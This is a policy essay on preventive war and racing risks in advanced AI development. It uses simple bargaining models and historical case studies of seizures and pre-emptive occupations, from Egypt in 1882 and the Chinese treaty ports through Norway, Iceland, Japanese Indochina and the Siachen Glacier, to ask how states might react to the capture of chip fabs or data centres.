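The first difficulty is that an aggressive government would also want to look peaceful. Suppose the United States spends a large sum just to prove its good intentions. A government that planned to dominate the world would gladly spend as much, because it would have even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it prepared. Rivals therefore learn very little from spending that costs a government the same whatever it does later.

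A better assurance is a deposit that the leader loses if it breaks its promise, which Patell and Guest suggest holding in escrow. But in their model the deposit has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise, and world domination might be worth more than any deposit. They call this the power shift problem, and it is the main weakness of restraint. Reputation has the same limit, because a state that no longer needs other countries has little reason to care what they think.

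A government's intentions can also change. In the model, a rival holds off only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being trampled. If war would do the rival 20 units of harm and being trampled would do 100, a chance above 20% is enough to make it attack, even if it completely trusts the present government. An American president can be elected only twice, so this is a serious problem for any promise about what the country will do in ten years.

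The United States could instead try to build AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help trample anyone. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably refuse to help with this. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no other system in a secret data centre, and inspections thorough enough to show this might reveal military and commercial secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe raise a similar problem in Kreps and colleagues' collection. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

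The United States doesn't have to fully convince a rival of its restraint, though. The rival may doubt that AI can bring total domination, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would want to trample anyone. If the rival gives each of these three things a 50% chance, it sees a 12.5% chance of being trampled, which is too low to justify war in the example above. If it later raises the first two chances to 80%, the United States can keep the risk low enough only by persuading it that the chance of wanting to trample anyone is no more than about 31%.

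A state that has just seized a fab would find that last step much harder, because its promises would be about the same kind of behaviour that had alarmed its rivals. Restraint is therefore more likely to work for a leader that built its lead itself than for one that gained it by seizure.

### Surviving a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead want the United States to be able to cope if a rival gets ahead. Their strategy combines a more resilient AI industry with ways to counter the military capabilities that an adversary might gain from AI. They present it as a way to avoid disaster whatever course the path to AGI takes, not as a way to win the race or slow it down.

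Resilience can affect both sides' decisions. A rival has less reason to attack a state's AI industry if the industry can survive the attack, and the state has less reason to attack or seize the rival's infrastructure if it can survive the rival's lead. In the earlier example, an attack that prevented a rival's lead was worth 25 to a government that would lose 100 if the rival exploited that lead. If better defences cut the loss to 50, the attack is worth only 12.5.

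Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds the economic argument that a country that loses the first sprint could still pull ahead later if it is more resilient than its competitors. This makes losing the sprint less frightening, as long as there is a later stage in which to catch up.

Rideout's main weakness is that it can't do much if AGI is as powerful as the people most worried about it believe. A government can strengthen its power grid and spread out its data centres, but it can't easily prepare for weapons that nobody has invented. The strategy works best if the lead brings a large but limited advantage, and then the danger of preventive war is lower anyway. Still, governments don't know which situation they are in, and resilience would help in the milder ones.

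Building extra data centres and power plants could also alarm rivals. They make an AI industry harder to destroy, but they also let it train larger models, so a rival that sees twenty new sites may think a race is under way. Defences that don't help train models, such as spare electrical transformers or better protection for hospitals' computers, would cause less alarm.

### Where the four views part

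The four views disagree partly about how much a captor could use what it seized. Seizing first is most attractive if a fab keeps producing under its new owner. If production stops, the captor has denied chips to its rival but gained few itself, and the rival has less reason to fear a permanent shift in power. Those who rely on sabotage think a rival could stop production even if the captor could otherwise keep it going. Output in the years after a seizure is therefore important evidence, and so is how long the rival expected the captor to take to restore production.

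They also disagree about substitutes. In the argument for seizing first, the rival gives up because it has no substitute. But a state with no substitute may also be the one most tempted to attack. A rival is more likely to enter the race when a substitute is expensive but within reach. A rival that builds nothing could therefore have decided either that it is safe or that building is hopeless.

Third parties could help or hinder the seizer. Suppliers could join an embargo and shut down a captured fab without anyone attacking it, or they could keep trading and make the seizer stronger. Other governments might copy the seizer and take assets themselves. The case for seizing first depends on most third parties doing nothing, while those who think seizures provoke rivals expect at least some to arm or start similar programmes.

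The last disagreement is about whether denial slows a rival or speeds it up. It can do both. Suppose a country could have bought 100 units of compute a year, but a cut-off leaves it with 20 units a year of its own production, which then grows by 60% a year. Its production passes 100 units in the fifth year, and by then it no longer depends on foreign suppliers. But if its purchases would also have grown by 60% a year, it never catches up with what it could have bought. The right test of whether denial has backfired is to compare the compute the rival has with what it would have had if it had been able to keep buying, but people who say denial has backfired often point to the growth of the rival's own industry instead.

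## Do third parties follow? Egypt, the Chinese ports and the Spratly Islands

Governments with no part in a dispute may respond to a seizure by taking something similar. Three episodes are often cited as examples. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, and within a few years European states were dividing up most of Africa. Germany took a Chinese harbour in November 1897, and Russia, Britain and France each had one by the following spring. In the Spratly Islands, five governments have occupied islets and reefs one after another. A state that moves second may have been planning to move anyway, so the order of events suggests imitation but does not prove it.

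### Egypt and the partition of Africa

Egypt was nominally an Ottoman province in 1882, and its ruler owed huge sums to European bankers. The Suez Canal, which ran through Egypt, was Britain's shortest sea route to India. Gresham College's *Great Britain and the 'Scramble for Africa'* recounts that the British government bought 45% of the canal company's shares in 1875, a day before the French government tried to do the same. A nationalist revolt began in September 1881, and about 50 Europeans and 170 Egyptians died in riots in Alexandria the following June. British warships then destroyed the city's coastal batteries, and on 13 September 1882 a British army defeated the Egyptians at Tel el-Kebir. Faulkner's *All Sir Garnet!* treats this battle as the opening of the scramble for Africa.

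The canal kept working, so Britain could use what it had taken. The main alternative was the much longer voyage round the Cape of Good Hope. British troops stayed until the 1950s. France, which had shared control of Egypt's finances with Britain, lost its position there.

In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), the historians Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued that Britain's occupation of Egypt set off the partition of Africa. In Cain's (1980) summary of their argument, the immediate cause was the breakdown of Britain's informal influence in Egypt, which forced it to take direct control to protect the canal. France, angry at its exclusion, then looked for compensation in West Africa. Britain needed German support over Egypt, so Bismarck could ask for a free hand elsewhere in Africa in return. Later, on this account, Britain took Uganda and Kenya to protect the upper Nile, which supplied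 Egypt's water.

The dates partly support the thesis. In September 1880 the explorer Pierre de Brazza signed a treaty with a ruler on the Congo that gave France a claim there. The French parliament ratified it in November 1882, about ten weeks after Tel el-Kebir. Germany declared its first African protectorate in April 1884, 19 months after the battle, and the powers met in Berlin that November to discuss the Congo.

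But France and Leopold II of Belgium had entered the race for African territory before Britain took Egypt. Paris could ratify Brazza's treaty so quickly only because he had signed it two years before the battle. French troops had been pushing inland from Senegal since 1879. That same year Henry Morton Stanley began building stations on the Congo for Leopold, and the rivalry there between Leopold and France had nothing to do with Egypt. France also made Tunisia a protectorate in May 1881, 16 months before Tel el-Kebir. Britain had told France in 1878, while acquiring Cyprus, that it would not object.

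Robinson and Gallagher partly allowed for a common cause. In a passage reproduced by The Victorian Web, they wrote that the danger of a general Ottoman collapse did more than any other cause to set off the partition of Africa. If so, the French move into Tunisia and the British move into Egypt were both responses to Ottoman weakness, and neither necessarily caused the other. In a later essay, *The Partition of Africa*, they gave more weight to events within Africa.

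Hopkins, in *The Victorians and Africa*, denies that the British occupation of Egypt precipitated the scramble in either West or East Africa. He also argues that Britain acted because its interests in Egypt were important and expanding, rather than reluctantly to save the canal from disorder. That motive could have alarmed other governments more than a reluctant defence of the canal, because it suggested that Britain might send an army wherever its investments grew.

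Particularly little evidence supports the Nile argument. *The Scramble for East Africa* follows the British government's internal discussions from the autumn of 1884. Clement Hill, a Foreign Office official, wanted Britain to establish a position on the East African coast because of trade, the suppression of slavery and the sea route round the Cape. He did not mention Egypt or Suez. A War Office paper of August 1886 assumed that a war with France would close the canal to merchant ships. A government that expected to lose the canal in wartime had little reason to occupy Uganda to protect the canal.

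Hill was more worried that France or Germany might take the Kilimanjaro region first, and wrote that it was "now or never". Carl Peters and other German colonisers were already at work to the south, and Germany declared a protectorate in March 1885. Britain and Germany later divided the region by caravan route, with Britain getting the route to Mombasa and Germany the route to Pangani. British officials had decided to compete before any seizure took place, because they expected one.

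Britain's occupation of Egypt therefore probably sped up a partition of Africa that had already begun. Germany's bargain with Britain is the strongest part of Robinson and Gallagher's case, and it depends on neither fear nor imitation. Britain needed other governments' consent to run Egypt as it wished, and got it by letting them take land elsewhere. A state that captured a chip factory might likewise have to overlook other governments' seizures to keep its suppliers' goodwill.

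### The Chinese ports, 1897 to 1898

After China lost a war to Japan in 1895, foreign governments concluded that it could no longer defend its coast. Germany wanted a harbour where its warships could refuel and get repairs without relying on other powers. According to van Dijk (2015), in *The Scramble for China*, Kaiser Wilhelm II secretly ordered the navy in the autumn of 1896 to plan an occupation of Jiaozhou Bay, and German diplomats drafted the proclamation months in advance. On 1 November 1897, attackers killed two German missionaries in the same province as the bay, which gave the Kaiser a pretext. German troops landed on 14 November, and the Chinese garrison did not fight. Within 160 days, three other powers had Chinese harbours of their own.

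| Power and port | First firm date | Days after the German landing | Earlier plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Port Arthur | Warships there by 25 December 1897 | 41 at most | Sought control of northern China from 1895, chiefly by railway |
| Britain, Weihaiwei | China agreed to a lease on 3 April 1898 | 140 | None; the cabinet had decided against seeking territory in January |
| France, Guangzhouwan | Landed on 22 April 1898 | 159 | Already seeking influence in the south |

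Russia is the hardest of the three to classify. It first protested, claiming that China had promised it first refusal on Jiaozhou, and threatened to send its own warships. Then it dropped the protest and took Port Arthur. Viktor Stoll, a historian at Cambridge, writes that Russia demanded the port as compensation for accepting the German seizure. Lukoianov dates the tsar's decision to 4 December 1897, 20 days after the German landing, or 32 if the date follows the old Russian calendar. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, the British minister in Beijing reported on 7 March 1898, the day after Germany signed its lease, hearing that Russia had demanded Port Arthur on the same terms.

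Skřivan and Skřivan (2021), in *British Interests and the Struggle of Russia and France for Leases*, think historians give Germany too much of the blame. They reject the claim of Sergei Witte, the Russian finance minister, that the German seizure first prompted Russian policy. Russia had been considering occupying Chinese territory since at least 1895, and in 1896 it obtained the right to run the last stretch of its Trans-Siberian Railway through Manchuria.

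However, they also report that Russia's leaders had agreed to leave Chinese affairs alone until they finished the railway. Witte wanted to control the region through trade and railways, and opposed taking Port Arthur. Russia already wanted northern China before the Germans landed, but the landing seems to have changed when and how Russia acted. The first train from St Petersburg reached Port Arthur in August 1902, so Russia may have acted more than four years earlier than it would have otherwise.

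Britain is a much clearer case of a bystander that followed. *The British Reaction*, another chapter by van Dijk, describes how the cabinet decided on 9 January 1898 not to seek territory unless circumstances forced it to. Hong Kong already served the navy well. Britain proposed that it and Russia agree on a division of influence, but Russia declined. In March Britain offered to stay out of the ports of the Bohai Sea, the gulf that leads towards Beijing, if Russia would leave Port Arthur alone. Russia declined again and signed its lease of the port on 27 March. A week later Britain got China's agreement to lease it Weihaiwei, some eighty miles away, for as long as Russia stayed in Port Arthur.

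Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, wrote in March that a new port "will not be useful, and will be expensive," but he thought public feeling required it. Stoll argues that the press and public opinion drove the decision almost alone, and that the government nearly fell in the week after Russia's move. Nobody formally consulted the Admiralty. The harbour was too shallow for the largest British warships, and the hills around it needed expensive fortifications. By 1902 the navy had given up the idea of a permanent base there and was using the harbour as a summer station.

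British ministers told Parliament that Weihaiwei would balance Port Arthur, but they said this after they had decided to take it. Salisbury's private remark supports Stoll. Stoll may still understate the cabinet's concern for British prestige in Beijing, though the lease did little for British prestige either. Lord Charles Beresford, an admiral and member of Parliament who toured China from October 1898, found that Chinese officials responded to his proposals by asking what Russia would say. Britain had done better in February 1898, before it took anything, when China promised not to hand any of the Yangtze valley, the centre of British trade, to another power.

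France had been seeking influence in the provinces next to French Indochina for several years, and in 1898 it obtained a Chinese promise not to cede them to anyone else, according to Chiculture, a Hong Kong educational site. The French landing at Guangzhouwan, which Omniatlas' *Asia Pacific 1898* dates to 22 April, extended that effort. France probably wanted something in the south anyway, but the other leases made a naval harbour an obvious request.

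Not every bystander got a port. Italy demanded Sanmen Bay in 1899 but gave up when China refused, so even a very weak owner could sometimes refuse a follower it did not fear. The United States took nothing and asked the other powers to keep China open to everyone's trade.

### Japan's slower answer

Japan had the strongest grievance. It had won Port Arthur in the war of 1894–95, but Russia, Germany and France had made it give the port back, and now Russia was taking it. Papers Past's *The Chinese Question*, a newspaper report from December 1897, describes great excitement in Japan and long cabinet meetings with military advisers.

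Yet Japan did not protest, on the grounds that Russia had called its occupation of Port Arthur temporary. In May 1898, once China had paid its war debt, Japan withdrew its troops from Weihaiwei and Britain moved in. The seizure of Port Arthur gave Japan another reason to keep building a much larger navy, but it cannot explain the decision to build one, because that programme had started in 1896.

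War began in February 1904, when Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, a little over six years after the Russian ships had arrived there. In the meantime, Russian troops had occupied Manchuria during the Boxer uprising of 1900, Japan had allied with Britain in 1902, and talks over Korea and Manchuria had failed. Skřivan and Skřivan note that Alexander Izvolsky, a later Russian foreign minister, traced the war to the decision to run the railway through Manchuria. The seizure of the port was one step in a longer Russian advance and probably wouldn't have caused a war by itself.

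The delay fits Bas and Coe's model, in which an attack tends to come late. Russia could send far more troops east as the railway improved, so Japan had reason not to wait much longer. Japan won the war and took over the Russian lease. According to 1914-1918-online's *Occupation during and after the War (China)*, it besieged the Germans in Jiaozhou from August to November 1914 and took that port too. Germany had held its port for 17 years and Russia for about seven. Both lost them to Japan, which had not joined the scramble for ports in 1898.

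### The Spratly Islands

The Spratlys are more than a hundred islets, reefs and shoals scattered between Vietnam and the Philippines. They had only about two square kilometres of natural dry land and no settled population. Governments want them for fishing, possible oil and gas, and control of the surrounding sea. A claimant could take an empty one with a few dozen marines and some building materials.

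Nationalist China put troops on Itu Aba, the largest islet in the Spratlys, in 1946 and withdrew them in 1950. In May 1956 a Filipino businessman, Tomás Cloma, proclaimed a territory of his own in the islands, and troops from Taiwan returned to Itu Aba within months. The Philippines occupied several islets in 1970 and 1971. In January 1974 China took South Vietnam's part of the Paracels, a separate group to the north, and within weeks South Vietnam garrisoned several of the Spratlys. Communist Vietnam took over those garrisons in 1975. Malaysia occupied Swallow Reef in 1983, and China landed at Fiery Cross Reef early in 1988.

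These gaps are long if each claimant was imitating the one before. About 14 years passed between Taiwan's return and the Philippine landings, and nine between South Vietnam's garrisons and Malaysia's. The claimants also gained other reasons to want the islands. Oil companies became interested around 1970, and a 1982 United Nations treaty gave coastal states rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Malaysia might well have occupied a reef near its coast even if nobody else had occupied one.

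The quick responses are better evidence. Taiwan returned within months of Cloma's proclamation, and South Vietnam moved within weeks of a defeat, though it had annexed the islands on paper the year before. South Vietnam was also trying to avoid losing more islands, so it was not a bystander. Early in 1988 China and Vietnam raced to put men on vacant reefs, and on 14 March Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash at Johnson South Reef.

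In early 1995, the Philippines discovered that China had put up buildings on Mischief Reef, about 130 nautical miles from the Philippine island of Palawan. The Philippines was too weak to remove them by force. In 1999, after China enlarged the buildings, the Philippines ran an old warship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground on nearby Second Thomas Shoal and left marines aboard. Malaysia occupied two more reefs the same year.

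In November 2002 China and the ten members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, signed a declaration pledging not to inhabit any more empty features. The declaration is not binding, and Taiwan did not sign it, but the claimants have since largely avoided putting permanent garrisons on new features. One reason may be that by 2002 they had already taken most of the features that were easy to hold.

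The claimants competed by building instead. From 2013 China dredged sand onto its seven reefs, creating about 1,300 hectares of land and three long runways, one of them on Mischief Reef. Vietnam began large-scale dredging in 2021, and by early 2025 it had made roughly 70% as much new land as China. This counts as joining the race, even though Vietnam was enlarging places it already held. The declaration also allowed countries to take control of a place without occupying it. In 2012 China took control of Scarborough Shoal, outside the Spratlys, by keeping patrol ships there without building anything.

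Second Thomas Shoal has been one of the most dangerous places in the dispute. In June 2024 Chinese coastguards confronted Philippine sailors taking supplies to the *Sierra Madre* and injured one of them. The next month the two governments agreed on a temporary arrangement for supply trips. In April 2025 Chinese and Philippine parties each displayed flags on Sandy Cay, a set of sandbanks near the Philippine-held island of Thitu, and left. A Chinese coastguard ship rammed a Philippine government vessel near Thitu that October. China and ASEAN had aimed to finish a fuller code of conduct in 2026.

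### When following is cheap

Third parties in all three cases still had many similar assets to choose from. The existing owners were too weak to stop most of them or, in the Spratlys, had no one stationed there. Seizing an asset often took only a few warships or a small garrison.

When assets are cheap, a state can have good reason to follow another's seizure even if it learns nothing new about their value. Suppose a bystander has a 50% chance of needing a harbour, which would be worth 20 to it if needed and nothing otherwise, and taking one costs 8. Taking one now is worth 2 on average. Waiting until it knows whether it needs one is worth 6 if a harbour is certain to still be free, and 5.7 if the chance of that is 95%, so it waits. If another state's seizure cuts that chance to 30%, waiting is worth only 1.8, so it takes a harbour now. Half the time it will end up with one it doesn't need,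 as Britain did at Weihaiwei. But if a harbour costs 12, taking one before knowing loses 2 on average, so the bystander waits however scarce harbours become.

These cases can't show how often bystanders follow, because all three were chosen because a scramble followed. Altman's counts of land grabs don't settle the question either. In at least one similar case, there was no scramble. In April 1885 the British navy occupied Port Hamilton, a group of Korean islands, to keep Russia from taking it. Korea was weak and had other harbours, but Russia promised not to occupy Korean territory, and Britain left in February 1887. A weak owner and other free harbours are evidently not enough to start a scramble if the main rivals can agree to hold back.

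Leading chip factories are harder to seize than harbours or reefs. Most of Intel's and Samsung's are in the United States and South Korea, which could defend them. If China seized TSMC, a third country would find it almost impossible to capture an equivalent. It would be more likely to stockpile chips, restrict exports of something China needed or pay for its own factories.

Data centres are more like the Chinese ports, because there are thousands of them and some stand outside their owners' home countries. A government that hosts a foreign company's data centre already controls the police and the electricity supply around it, so it could take the building by legal order without sending an army abroad. If one host did this and kept the chips running, others could copy it within days. The main penalty would come later, when the chips aged and the countries that make new ones refused to sell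 any. A government that still expected deliveries would have a strong reason not to follow, but one that had already lost them would give up much less.

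## Does occupying first keep an enemy out? Norway, Iceland, Indochina and Siachen

Britain occupied Port Hamilton in 1885 to keep Russia out, and a Russian promise settled the matter. Four later occupations took place during a war or when one was close, and an enemy's promise was much less reliable then. Germany and Britain both set out for Norway in April 1940, and Britain landed in Iceland a month later. Japan moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, mainly to get bases for a further advance. In 1984 India reached the passes above the Siachen Glacier a few days before Pakistan planned to.

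Occupying first worked in the narrow sense that all four occupiers kept their enemies out for years, but the consequences differed widely. Britain took Iceland without a fight, while Japan was at war with the United States within five months of occupying southern Indochina.

### Norway, 1940

At the start of the Second World War, Germany imported about six million tons of Swedish iron ore a year. About half of it passed through Narvik, an ice-free port in northern Norway, according to Ziemke's *The German Decision To Invade Norway and Denmark*. The ore ships sailed south through the Leads, a passage between the Norwegian coast and its islands, where Norway's neutrality protected them from the British navy. In October 1939 and again in January 1940, the German naval staff argued against invading Norway because an invasion would end that protection.

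Admiral Erich Raeder, who commanded the German navy, wanted submarine bases in Norway and worried that Britain would take them first. Hitler showed little interest until the Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November. Britain and France might now send troops to help the Finns, and would probably occupy Norwegian ports on the way. On 14 December Hitler ordered his staff to work out how to take Norway.

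He had some reason to worry. By early February 1940 Britain and France had agreed to send an expedition in mid-March. Officially it was meant to help Finland, but the main British force would land at Narvik and occupy the railway that ran through the Swedish ore fields. The Allies saw little need to hurry, because they were convinced that Germany couldn't reach that part of Norway.

Then the *Altmark*, a German tanker carrying 300 captured British seamen, entered Norwegian waters on its way home. On 16 February the British destroyer *Cossack* followed it into a fjord, where the destroyer's crew ignored protests from two Norwegian torpedo boats and freed the prisoners after a short fight. Hitler concluded that Britain would no longer respect Norway's neutrality, and three days later he ordered his planners to speed up.

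On 12 March the Allies decided to land at Narvik and go further only if the Norwegians did not seriously resist. Finland made peace that night, and the Allies called off the landing. Most of the German high command now thought the danger had passed for the time being, and even Raeder briefly doubted that Germany still needed to invade. Hitler went ahead because he believed Britain would eventually try again to cut off the ore. He was also under pressure to act soon because the navy had stopped all its other operations to prepare, and after mid-April the nights would be too short to hide its ships.

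The Allies tried again at the end of March, when they agreed to lay mines in the Leads, expecting this to provoke Germany. Under a second plan, R 4, troops would sail for Narvik, Trondheim and Bergen as soon as the Germans landed in Norway or showed that they intended to. The Allies meant to lay the mines on 5 April, but a quarrel between Britain and France over a separate plan to mine the Rhine delayed them until 8 April. By then German warships were moving up the Norwegian coast, and they landed troops the next morning.

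Ziemke finds no evidence that Hitler knew about the British mines or Plan R 4, which suggests that they did not trigger the German invasion. He thinks Hitler would hardly have risked his navy if he had known that the British fleet would be in the same waters. The *Altmark* incident and the earlier Allied talk of helping Finland brought the invasion forward.

This kind of expectation can outweigh a real preference for leaving a country neutral. Suppose Norway was worth 60 to Germany if neutral, 40 if Germany occupied it, after subtracting the losses from the invasion, and nothing if Britain held it. Germany should then invade if it thinks the chance of Britain occupying Norway first is more than one-third. If Germany could expel the British later and end up with 30 after its losses, the threshold rises to two-thirds.

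General Walter Warlimont and the historian Walther Hubatsch both thought Germany could have waited in this way, because its attack on France would have forced the Allies to leave Norway, and Germany could then have occupied the country more easily. Events at Narvik support their view. The British navy trapped all ten destroyers that had carried the German force there, and Hitler came close to ordering his troops into Sweden, where they would have been interned. The Allies still had to leave in June because they were losing in France.

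Germany secured its ore route and gained new naval and air bases. But coastal forts near Oslo had sunk its newest cruiser, and at the end of June the German navy had only one heavy cruiser, two light cruisers and four destroyers fit for action. Ziemke judges that these losses cancelled out the navy's gains from the bases. The ore route also mattered less than it had in the winter, because Germany had since captured the French iron mines in Lorraine.

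Third parties both helped and hurt Germany. Sweden, now largely cut off from the West, kept selling it ore and let German soldiers cross its territory. Most of Norway's large merchant fleet was at sea or in foreign ports when Germany invaded, and it sailed for the Allies for the rest of the war. Hitler kept expecting an Allied invasion, so he left a large army in Norway until 1945, when it surrendered without having fought in any of the war's decisive battles.

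### Iceland, 1940 and 1941

Germany overran Denmark on the day it landed in Norway, and Britain responded by occupying the Faroe Islands and Iceland. British marines landed in the Faroes, a Danish possession, four days later. Iceland shared a king with Denmark but governed itself. It had declared itself neutral and turned down British protection, but Britain feared that Germany would set up bases there, beside Britain's Atlantic supply route. On 10 May, 746 British marines landed at Reykjavik without resistance.

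Hitler considered taking Iceland several times, as Fairchild recounts in *Decision to Land United States Forces in Iceland, 1941*. In June 1940 the German navy proposed landings at Reykjavik and Akureyri under the name Operation Ikarus. German planners thought they could probably get troops ashore but could not supply or defend them while Britain controlled the sea. The ships Germany had lost off Norway made this harder still. Germany also needed Iceland less once it held the French Atlantic coast, because its submarines could sail from there.

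This makes it hard to say how much the British garrison achieved. The Azores, Portuguese islands further south, offer a rough comparison. In May 1941 President Roosevelt told his forces to be ready within 30 days to get there before the Germans. The United States later dropped the plan, and Germany never landed. Germany might well have stayed out of an ungarrisoned Iceland too, though in 1940 a small force could have flown or slipped in before the British navy could stop it. Britain needed only a few hundred marines to guard against that.

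The British force grew from a few hundred men to about 20,000 by 1941, and Icelanders resented it. Many felt that protection from one side in the war invited an attack from the other, and their government disliked Britain's control over Iceland's export trade. As early as July 1940, Icelandic officials had asked whether the island could come under the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers out of the Western Hemisphere. They hoped that an American declaration might be enough to protect Iceland, or that Germany would not attack troops from a neutral country. *Marine Occupation of Iceland*, a US Marine Corps history, describes how Washington took nearly a month to answer and told its consul neither to encourage nor discourage the idea.

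American and British staff officers agreed early in 1941 that the US Army would relieve the British garrison in Iceland once the United States entered the war. In early June, Roosevelt decided to send American troops without waiting for that. Britain had suffered heavy losses in Greece and North Africa and needed its soldiers back. German submarines had also moved west, into a gap between the areas where British and Canadian ships escorted convoys.

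In May, War Department planners had thought it almost certain that Germany would declare war if American troops landed in Iceland. The marines arrived on 7 July, with the Icelandic government's reluctant consent, and Germany did not declare war. It had invaded the Soviet Union two weeks earlier, and Fairchild reports that the Americans had counted on the invasion to make a declaration of war less likely. By the autumn, American garrisons in the North Atlantic had orders to challenge any German warship or military aircraft that approached. *The North Atlantic Bases in Wartime* says that whether they opened fire now depended on Hitler. The Americans had left him with Schelling's "last clear chance" to avoid a fight, and he chose to avoid one.

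The occupation still brought the United States closer to war. Its navy needed to protect the route to Iceland and was soon escorting convoys that German submarines were hunting. In October 1941 a submarine sank the American destroyer *Reuben James*, killing about 100 men.

### Southern Indochina, July 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and depended on the United States for about 80% of its oil. Its leaders wanted to replace that oil with supplies from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, but the Dutch had resisted their demands for economic concessions. Japan already had troops in northern Indochina, then a French colony. It could use harbours and airfields in the south to threaten Singapore, the Philippines and the Indies.

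According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, Japan's leaders resolved on 2 July 1941 to advance into Indochina even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. On 19 July they gave the French government at Vichy what amounted to an ultimatum. Roosevelt offered Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if the colony became neutral. The offer would have met some of Japan's economic needs but not its wish for bases, and Japanese troops moved in the next day.

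Roosevelt then froze Japanese assets in the United States, with the support of the British and Dutch governments. American officials could still have licensed some oil sales under the freeze, but it became a full embargo, and no more American oil reached Japan. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* attributes the change to Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state. Roosevelt was away at the time, and when he came back he let the embargo stand, apparently because he didn't want to look like an appeaser.

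Most Japanese officers had not expected this. They thought the United States would tolerate a move into Indochina as long as Japan stayed out of Thailand and British Malaya. On 12 September the war minister told students to save fuel, in a speech held by JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records.

Japan had enough oil for about two years of peace or 18 months of war. If it kept using oil at the peacetime rate, waiting four months would leave enough for 15 months of war, and waiting 16 months would leave enough for only six. Japan was therefore a declining state in Fearon's sense, and its planners could measure the decline month by month.

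By mid-August the army and navy had agreed on a plan to seize the Indies, Malaya and the Philippines. On 6 September Japan's leaders gave the diplomats until early October. Fumimaro Konoye, the prime minister, wanted more time and was willing to make temporary concessions over China, but Hideki Tojo, the war minister, refused to withdraw the troops there. Konoye resigned in October and Tojo replaced him. On 5 November the leaders approved two last proposals to the United States and decided to fight if both failed.

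In the second proposal, Japan offered to leave southern Indochina at once. In return, the United States would supply oil, help Japan obtain raw materials from the Indies and stop interfering in its war in China. Japan was therefore willing to hand back the territory whose seizure had led the United States to cut off its oil, but by then the Americans wanted more than a return to the situation in June. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, thought accepting these terms would be close to surrender. Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December to stop the American fleet from interfering with the advance south.

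### Did the embargo cause the war?

Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, argues that the embargo provoked Japan instead of deterring it. Roosevelt's demands left Japan's leaders to choose between economic collapse and giving up their empire in China, and Record thinks no self-respecting Japanese leader could have agreed to give up the empire. He also thinks war was "probably inevitable" by the end of 1941, because Japan's ambitions in Asia were incompatible with American policy. On this view, the embargo mainly affected when the war began.

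Morton's account of Japanese preparations well before the freeze gives some support to the idea that Japan would have gone south anyway. The Japanese army made expansion into Southeast Asia part of its programme in 1936. In December 1940 it ordered three divisions to start training for the tropics, and a month later Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had his staff studying an attack on Pearl Harbor.

But armies prepare for many wars that their governments never start. Some historians read the bold language of 2 July mainly as a way to outmanoeuvre Yosuke Matsuoka, the foreign minister, who kept objecting to the move into Indochina and wanted to attack the Soviet Union instead. Japan's leading admirals did not want to fight the United States, and the navy had said it would do so only if the country's survival was at stake. Losing the oil met that condition and convinced people who had wanted to wait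 that waiting was the most dangerous choice.

Even if Japan went to war over the Indies, it did not have to begin by attacking the United States. One Japanese plan would have started in Malaya and bypassed the Philippines, in the hope of delaying American entry. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines could then cut Japan's supply line. The embargo explains much of Japan's hurry to seize the Indies but less of the decision to attack Pearl Harbor, which was partly military.

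The distinction between causing a war and timing it may also matter less than it seems. Japan's confidence depended heavily on Germany, and Morton notes that its government became more hesitant when the German advance in Russia slowed. If Japan had still had oil in the spring of 1942, after Germany's failure to take Moscow, its leaders might have put off the war again. A cause that moves a war forward by six months can then be the reason it happens at all. (A similar argument surrounds American controls on chips, though a data centre doesn't use up its chips as a fleet burns oil.)

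The embargo was also a response to Japan's seizure of southern Indochina, which Record treats as the immediate cause of the conflict. In July Japan could still have accepted Roosevelt's offer. Instead it occupied territory that made its neighbours fear for Malaya and the Indies, while it was still buying its fuel from their American ally.

### The Siachen Glacier, 1984

After their war in 1971, India and Pakistan agreed on a line of control through Kashmir that ended at a map point called NJ9842. They marked it no further because neither expected a fight over the ice beyond. India holds that the line should continue north along the Saltoro Ridge, which would put the 70-kilometre Siachen glacier on its side. Pakistan draws it north-east to the Karakoram Pass, which would give the glacier to Pakistan.

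In the 1970s and early 1980s Pakistan issued permits to foreign climbing parties, which India saw as a way of building up a claim. Indian soldiers began their own expeditions. In 1983 Pakistan began planning Operation Ababeel to occupy the heights. In the best-known account, India found out because Pakistan ordered its cold-weather clothing from a London supplier that also served the Indian army. However it found out, India knew it had to move before the snow melted.

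On 13 April 1984 Indian helicopters began landing soldiers near Bilafond La, a pass at 5,450 metres. According to the usual account, Pakistan had planned to start its own operation four days later. Indian troops also took Sia La, further north. By the time the Pakistanis climbed towards the ridge, the Indians were above them.

Pakistan spent years trying to get the heights back. Its commandos set up a post on one of the highest points overlooking Bilafond La, and in June 1987 India captured it with a force of 75 men. A Pakistani attack near the same pass failed that September. India secured Gyong La, at the southern end of the ridge, in 1989, and drove off another Pakistani assault in the summer of 1992. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers occupied heights near Kargil, far to the south-west, partly to threaten the road that supplied Indian troops in Ladakh and on the glacier. India regained those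 heights in the short war that followed.

Soldiers on Siachen serve above 6,000 metres, and far more have died from altitude sickness, cold, avalanches and falls into crevasses than in combat. More than 1,200 Indian soldiers had died there by 2025, about one every 12 days since the occupation began. Pakistan's total is harder to establish. Its worst single loss came on 7 April 2012, when an avalanche buried a base at Gayari and killed 129 soldiers and 11 civilians.

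The two armies have observed a ceasefire since November 2003 but have stayed where they are. India and Pakistan have discussed a joint withdrawal since the 1980s. India wants both sides to record their present positions first, but Pakistan resists because this might look like accepting those positions. India's caution comes from the commitment problem. If it left and Pakistan then took the passes, India would have to attack uphill, which has gone badly for Pakistan.

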